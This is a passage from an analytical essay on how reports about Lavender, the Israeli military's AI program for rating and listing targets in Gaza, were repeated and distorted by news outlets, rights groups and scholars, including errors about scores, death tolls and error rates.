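Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from Dwoskin's article. Their study of how American cadets respond to advice from algorithms, *What is Human in Judgment?*, states in a footnote that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. Commanders did choose how much error to tolerate, but Dwoskin's sources described some attacks with no corroboration, so her article is a poor basis for dismissing the reports of hasty checks.

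### Could it have scored nearly everyone?

None of these sources independently confirms that Lavender rated almost the whole population. In the Post's account, "each person" most naturally means each person on the lists of potential militants. Human Rights Watch writes that Lavender scores "residents of Gaza", without saying how many. The legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak do say that everyone in Gaza gets a score between 1 and 100, in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about their paper on Lavender and the laws of war. But Rehak credits journalistic investigations for what he knows about the data and links to Abraham's article, so their statement adds no new evidence. The Post's "percentage score" comes closest to confirming the scale, though it fits a range of 0 to 100 as well as 1 to 100.

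A program can score only people it has data on. Gaza had 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions before October 2023, according to figures from its telecommunications ministry cited by Human Rights Watch. That is about 45 for every 100 residents, and fewer people may have had their own phone, since one person can hold two subscriptions. The Guardian's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, a joint investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call, found that Unit 8200 had a vast store of intercepted Palestinian communications. Such a store could contain detailed information about phone users, but it would contain little about older people without phones and almost nothing about toddlers.

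The army had other kinds of data, though. Abraham's sources said its surveillance systems could link everyone in Gaza to a family house, and Rehak lists payments and family relations among the information available to Israel. A small child might therefore have a row in the table with an address and a father's name, and the program could produce a score from that. Most children's scores would presumably be very low. A fighter's child might score higher, since the sources said Lavender sometimes flagged militants' relatives by mistake. One source said it marked some minors as targets, because being over 17 "was not a condition". This suggests that the program had no strict age limit, but a 16-year-old with a phone leaves far more data than an infant.

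Once the table exists, a computer could also score two million people quickly, and an army looking for operatives it doesn't know about has good reason to search as widely as it can. The claim is therefore technically plausible. It is also less remarkable than it sounds, because a score of 1 might mean only that the program had found nothing.

The colonel's "close circle" suggests a narrower design, in which the program scores only people with some connection to a known operative. Even that could cover much of Gaza's population. To use invented numbers, if the army began with 20,000 known operatives and each had 50 contacts, the circle could include up to a million people, though the total would be lower because many operatives would share contacts. Lavender might then have rated a large part of the population, but "almost every single person" would be an exaggeration. The only evidence for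 that stronger claim is still what Abraham's sources said.

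## How the claim changed as it was repeated

The wording of the claim began to change within a day. One of the more careful early versions came from Meyer (2024), in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, a Fortune newsletter of 4 April. Meyer wrote that Lavender scored "almost everyone in Gaza" from one to 100, which matches Abraham's "almost every single person", and called people with high scores "potential assassination targets". Meyer also warned that Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts.

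International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* omits the "almost" and says "Each Palestinian is assigned a ranking from 1 to 100." Two sentences earlier, it says Lavender analysed data from "nearly all 2.3 million Palestinians" in Gaza. The omission removed the only hedge in the claim, whose weakest point is how many people had a score.

Much of the early coverage left out the rating. The Conversation, Common Dreams, Dawn's *Israeli officers say AI permitted killing 15-20 civilians for every junior Hamas* (2024) and *Israel’s lethal AI* by Nover focused on the list of targets and the civilians killed in the strikes. They reported that a program marked tens of thousands of people, but not that it had supposedly scored the whole population first.

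Social media posts were less precise. On 4 April the Palestinian outlet Quds News Network wrote that Israel had used Lavender "to target over 37,000 individuals", in a post that International Business Times UK embedded. +972 Magazine had written of "as many as 37,000" suspects, so the post turned a maximum into a minimum and described suspects as targets. Another user thought that +972 Magazine had used two names for one system, Habsora in November 2023 and Lavender in April. They are separate programs, and Habsora (the Gospel) recommends buildings as targets.

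By 21 April the newsletter *Metadata Massacres* had turned the process into a numbered list, in which anyone who scored at or above the threshold had "become a human target". It also attributed the examples of suspicious behaviour to "Yoav" and his book, confusing Col. Yoav, who gave the lecture, with Y.S., who wrote the book. This error makes two pieces of outside evidence look like one.

### Human rights groups, an encyclopedia and academic papers

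Human rights groups mostly accepted that the rating existed. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) asks why "Lavender's ratings" are "problematic and risky", which takes the ratings for granted. The digital rights group Access Now credited +972 Magazine for the point about civilian employees in the training data, but made the claim stronger. Abraham's source had said that including them made mistakes more likely, while Access Now wrote that it resulted in Lavender flagging the wrong people.

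An online encyclopedia's entry on AI-assisted targeting in Gaza does not mention the rating. It describes Lavender as a database listing tens of thousands of men and says that +972 Magazine's accounts do not explain how the program reaches its conclusions. This is an overstatement, because Abraham described the training data, the features, the rating and the cutoff, though not the calculation that produces a score.

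Academic authors kept the score but sometimes changed what it measures. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, February 2026), which mainly argues that writers should be precise about which military system they mean, describes Lavender as ranking people by the likelihood "that they pose a threat". Abraham's sources said it rated how likely someone was to be a militant. These are different measures, because a wounded fighter may belong to Hamas's military wing and threaten nobody, and an angry civilian may be dangerous without belonging to any group. A program that learns from a list of members can at best recognize other members, so calling its output a threat score implies a judgement that nobody has said it makes.

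In *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, Radeljić (2026) quotes two scholars, Qandeel and Erdener Topak, who also refer to "threat scores" when describing Israeli surveillance as a whole. They add that the system works by "continuously lowering the threshold for killings and destruction". For Lavender, at least, B. described a cutoff that moved with the demand for targets and could go back up.

### Errors about scores, deaths and strikes

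The most common error is to treat a score as if it led directly to an attack. According to Gizmodo's *The Destruction in Gaza Is What the Future of AI Warfare Looks*, "If the score is high, the person becomes the target of missile attacks." Woodcock similarly wrote in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* that everyone above the threshold "becomes a target for military strikes". +972 Magazine, quoted by International Business Times UK, wrote that a person with a high rating "automatically becomes a potential target for assassination". If the program rated nearly everyone, more than 98 percent of the people with a score were below the cutoff even when the list was longest. Those above it still had to pass a human check, and the army had to find them at home.

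Woodcock's shorthand is easier to defend for junior suspects early in the war, because the officers said there was barely any human check on them. But it is wrong as a description of the software, which Woodcock had just called "not an attack system" and placed at an earlier stage than the strike.

The figure of 37,000 is the largest number of people Lavender marked at any one time, not the number killed through it. The officers did not know how many of those marked the army attacked. The figure is easy to mistake for a death toll because the total death toll in April 2024 was close to it. Common Dreams reported that Lavender had "played a part" in the killing of at least 32,975 Palestinians. An editor's introduction to Fang's *Ghost in a rhetorical machine* said Lavender and the Gospel helped to "coordinate the mass killing of more than 30,000 Palestinians". Both death tolls cover everyone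 killed in the war, by any weapon and for any reason.

The recorded toll was then below 37,000, so Lavender could not have accounted for 37,000 of those deaths. The toll was probably incomplete, but the true number would have had to be far higher for Lavender to have caused that many, because strikes on family homes also killed people whom nobody had marked. A reader today could easily miss the error, because Gaza's health ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026. Abraham himself wrote in +972 Magazine that "thousands" of Palestinians had died because of the program's decisions, most of them women, children or others not involved in the fighting.

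Another calculation in Common Dreams treated a limit as an average. The entrepreneur Arnaud Bertrand said that 20 civilians killed for one target "works out to about 95% civilian deaths". The arithmetic is right, but 20 was the most civilian deaths that officers said they could accept for a junior suspect, and many strikes may have killed fewer. Some may have killed more, since the army estimated how many people were in a house without watching it.

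Some writers described the program as giving the orders. Dawn's headline said "AI permitted killing 15-20 civilians", although the article correctly attributes the decision to the army. The Conversation wrote that "Lavender loosened the targeting criteria" to include lower-ranking people. In Abraham's account, commanders loosened the criteria after 7 October, and the program then helped them find enough names. Nover wrote that the army had used the tool "to order strikes", and Radeljić described warfare in which "decisions to kill are delegated to opaque computational systems". Radeljić even lists Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, among the systems that reportedly automate the choice of targets.

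+972 Magazine bears some responsibility for the impression that Lavender acted without human control. Its headline called Lavender "The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza", and the article blamed deaths on "the AI program's decisions". But the article also described officers who approved each target. In a follow-up, +972 Magazine objected to commentators who had imagined AI weapons "killing at whim", and the experts it consulted blamed "concerted human decisions". Wood and colleagues class Lavender as decision support rather than as an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a human giving the order at the time.

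### Ten percent of whom?

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, June 2026), a comparison of six surveillance systems, lists "a 10% identification error margin" among the features that make Lavender dangerous, without specifying 10 percent of whom. Nover likewise gave a "10% error rate". The summary in the original +972 Magazine article was no clearer, referring to "errors" in "approximately 10 percent of cases", but further down Abraham specified that he meant 10 percent of the human targets.

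A reader who takes the 10 percent figure as a share of Gaza's population would conclude that Lavender misidentified 230,000 people, more than six times as many as it ever marked. Ten percent of the people marked at the peak is 3,700. International Business Times UK correctly applied the percentage to the people marked, but changed it to "at least 10 percent of the targets". The army's check did not establish 10 percent as a minimum, though the true share may well have been higher.

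### What the military confirmed, and what its denial proves

In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Woodcock said that the Israeli military describes Lavender as "an advanced system to track down and target militants". The military has published almost the opposite description, of a database that cross-references intelligence and is not a list of people to attack. Sania and colleagues wrote that an official statement "justifies the usage of Lavender". This is closer to the military's position, because the military does defend its analysts' use of the database, but it has never confirmed a rating, a cutoff or a list of 37,000 people. Nover wrote more cautiously in April 2024 that the IDF "did not deny the existence of Lavender".

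The army's denial did not settle the matter in its favour either. International Business Times UK said in a subheading that the IDF "refutes claims of using AI to identify terrorists", but to refute a claim is to disprove it, and the army only rejected this one. It published no records to support its denial and did not explain Col. Yoav's lecture. A denial from the accused institution is some evidence, particularly when it is specific, but it does not make anonymous testimony false. Elliott thought much of what both sides said could be true at once.

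### A defender and a critic in 2026

*NAZA* revived the claim, and some supporters of the army did not repeat its denial. Neustein (2026), in *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, an opinion piece for Israel National News, accepted that Lavender turned mass intelligence into "actionable targets" and called this a "mechanical necessity". Neustein argued that human analysts could not have produced tens of thousands of targets within weeks, at a time when Hamas held more than 240 hostages, Israel faced enemies on several fronts, and its allies wanted a short war. Neustein concluded that without automation the army would have given up on individual targets and resorted to "blunt, old-fashioned geographic flattening".

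In this defence, Neustein concedes much of what the military disputes. Less than two weeks earlier, the army had insisted that only human personnel select and approve strikes. Neustein also calls the targets "precise", without addressing the officers who described 20-second checks and phones used by people other than the intended targets. Automation may have changed how the army chose its targets, but the war had still damaged or destroyed about 78 percent of Gaza's structures by July 2025, according to a United Nations satellite analysis.

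The 78 percent figure appears in an essay on the other side of the argument. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, published by +972 Magazine on 30 November, Ben Daniel (2026) wrote that AI "turns the people of Gaza into scores on a list". As a summary of the 2024 report, this conflates the scores, which supposedly covered nearly everyone, with the list, which contained only the people above the cutoff. The essay accepts that a human signs off on each strike, but argues that this means little when officers approve targets in seconds.

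Its larger claim is that Israel's leaders already intended mass killing and that AI gave them the means. Ben Daniel recounts a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, at which the chief of staff reported strikes on 1,500 targets and Netanyahu demanded to know why it was not 5,000. By 10 November the army had announced 15,000. By these figures, the army struck 750 targets a day in the first two days and about 410 a day over the next 33. The fastest bombing therefore came before the army approved the sweeping use of Lavender's lists, about two weeks into the war, so the figures do not show that AI sped up the bombing.

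The better version of the argument is that AI could still have kept the campaign going after the army used up the targets it had prepared before the war. But Netanyahu's reported reply, "I don't care about targets", suggests that he would have wanted the bombing to continue even without a list. Ben Daniel answers that the software made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. Counting targets cannot test that claim, because it is about legal cover.

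Neustein and Ben Daniel are opponents, but they agree that AI made targeting on this scale possible. Their agreement is weak evidence, because each needs the claim for their argument, one to excuse the army and the other to condemn it.

### The same six interviews

The day after Ben Daniel's essay appeared, the Turkish state news agency Anadolu published *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026), which reported the essay as the findings of an investigation in Israel. Ben Daniel had written that AI can generate targets "by the thousands" and that officers can approve them "in seconds". Anadolu wrote that the AI systems produce thousands of targets within seconds. It also wrote that the army began using the systems after Netanyahu's outburst, although Unit 8200 had been using such tools since at least 2021.

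Writers have often presented old testimony as new evidence. An opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) described the +972 Magazine report as one "which it confirmed in interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers". The report was based on those interviews, so they could not also confirm it. Radeljić wrote that a UN special rapporteur's report of June 2025 was "confirming" that the military had developed Lavender and similar systems to generate lists of targets. The sentence Radeljić quotes from that report only asserts this, and a rapporteur who repeats published findings gives them more authority but adds no new testimony.

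Plurals also make the sourcing look broader than it is. Sania and colleagues cite "investigative reports" that analysts spent only 20 seconds on a target, but that figure came from one officer. Wood and colleagues say in a footnote that information on Lavender comes mainly from reporters who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts, but the two articles they cite, Abraham's and the Guardian's, draw on the same interviews. The Conversation had noted in April 2024 that the Guardian's report was "based on the same sources".

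Some later accounts drew on more than Abraham's article. The Washington Post had three sources of its own, though they may overlap with Abraham's, and Human Rights Watch worked partly from the lecture and the book. *Kill Lists*, in the London Review of Books, takes its account of algorithmic kill lists from "+972 Magazine and other outlets", but its author also spent several months talking to people about the subject. But the specific claim that nearly everyone in Gaza had a score from 1 to 100 can be traced to Abraham's article in every one of these retellings that gives a source for it.
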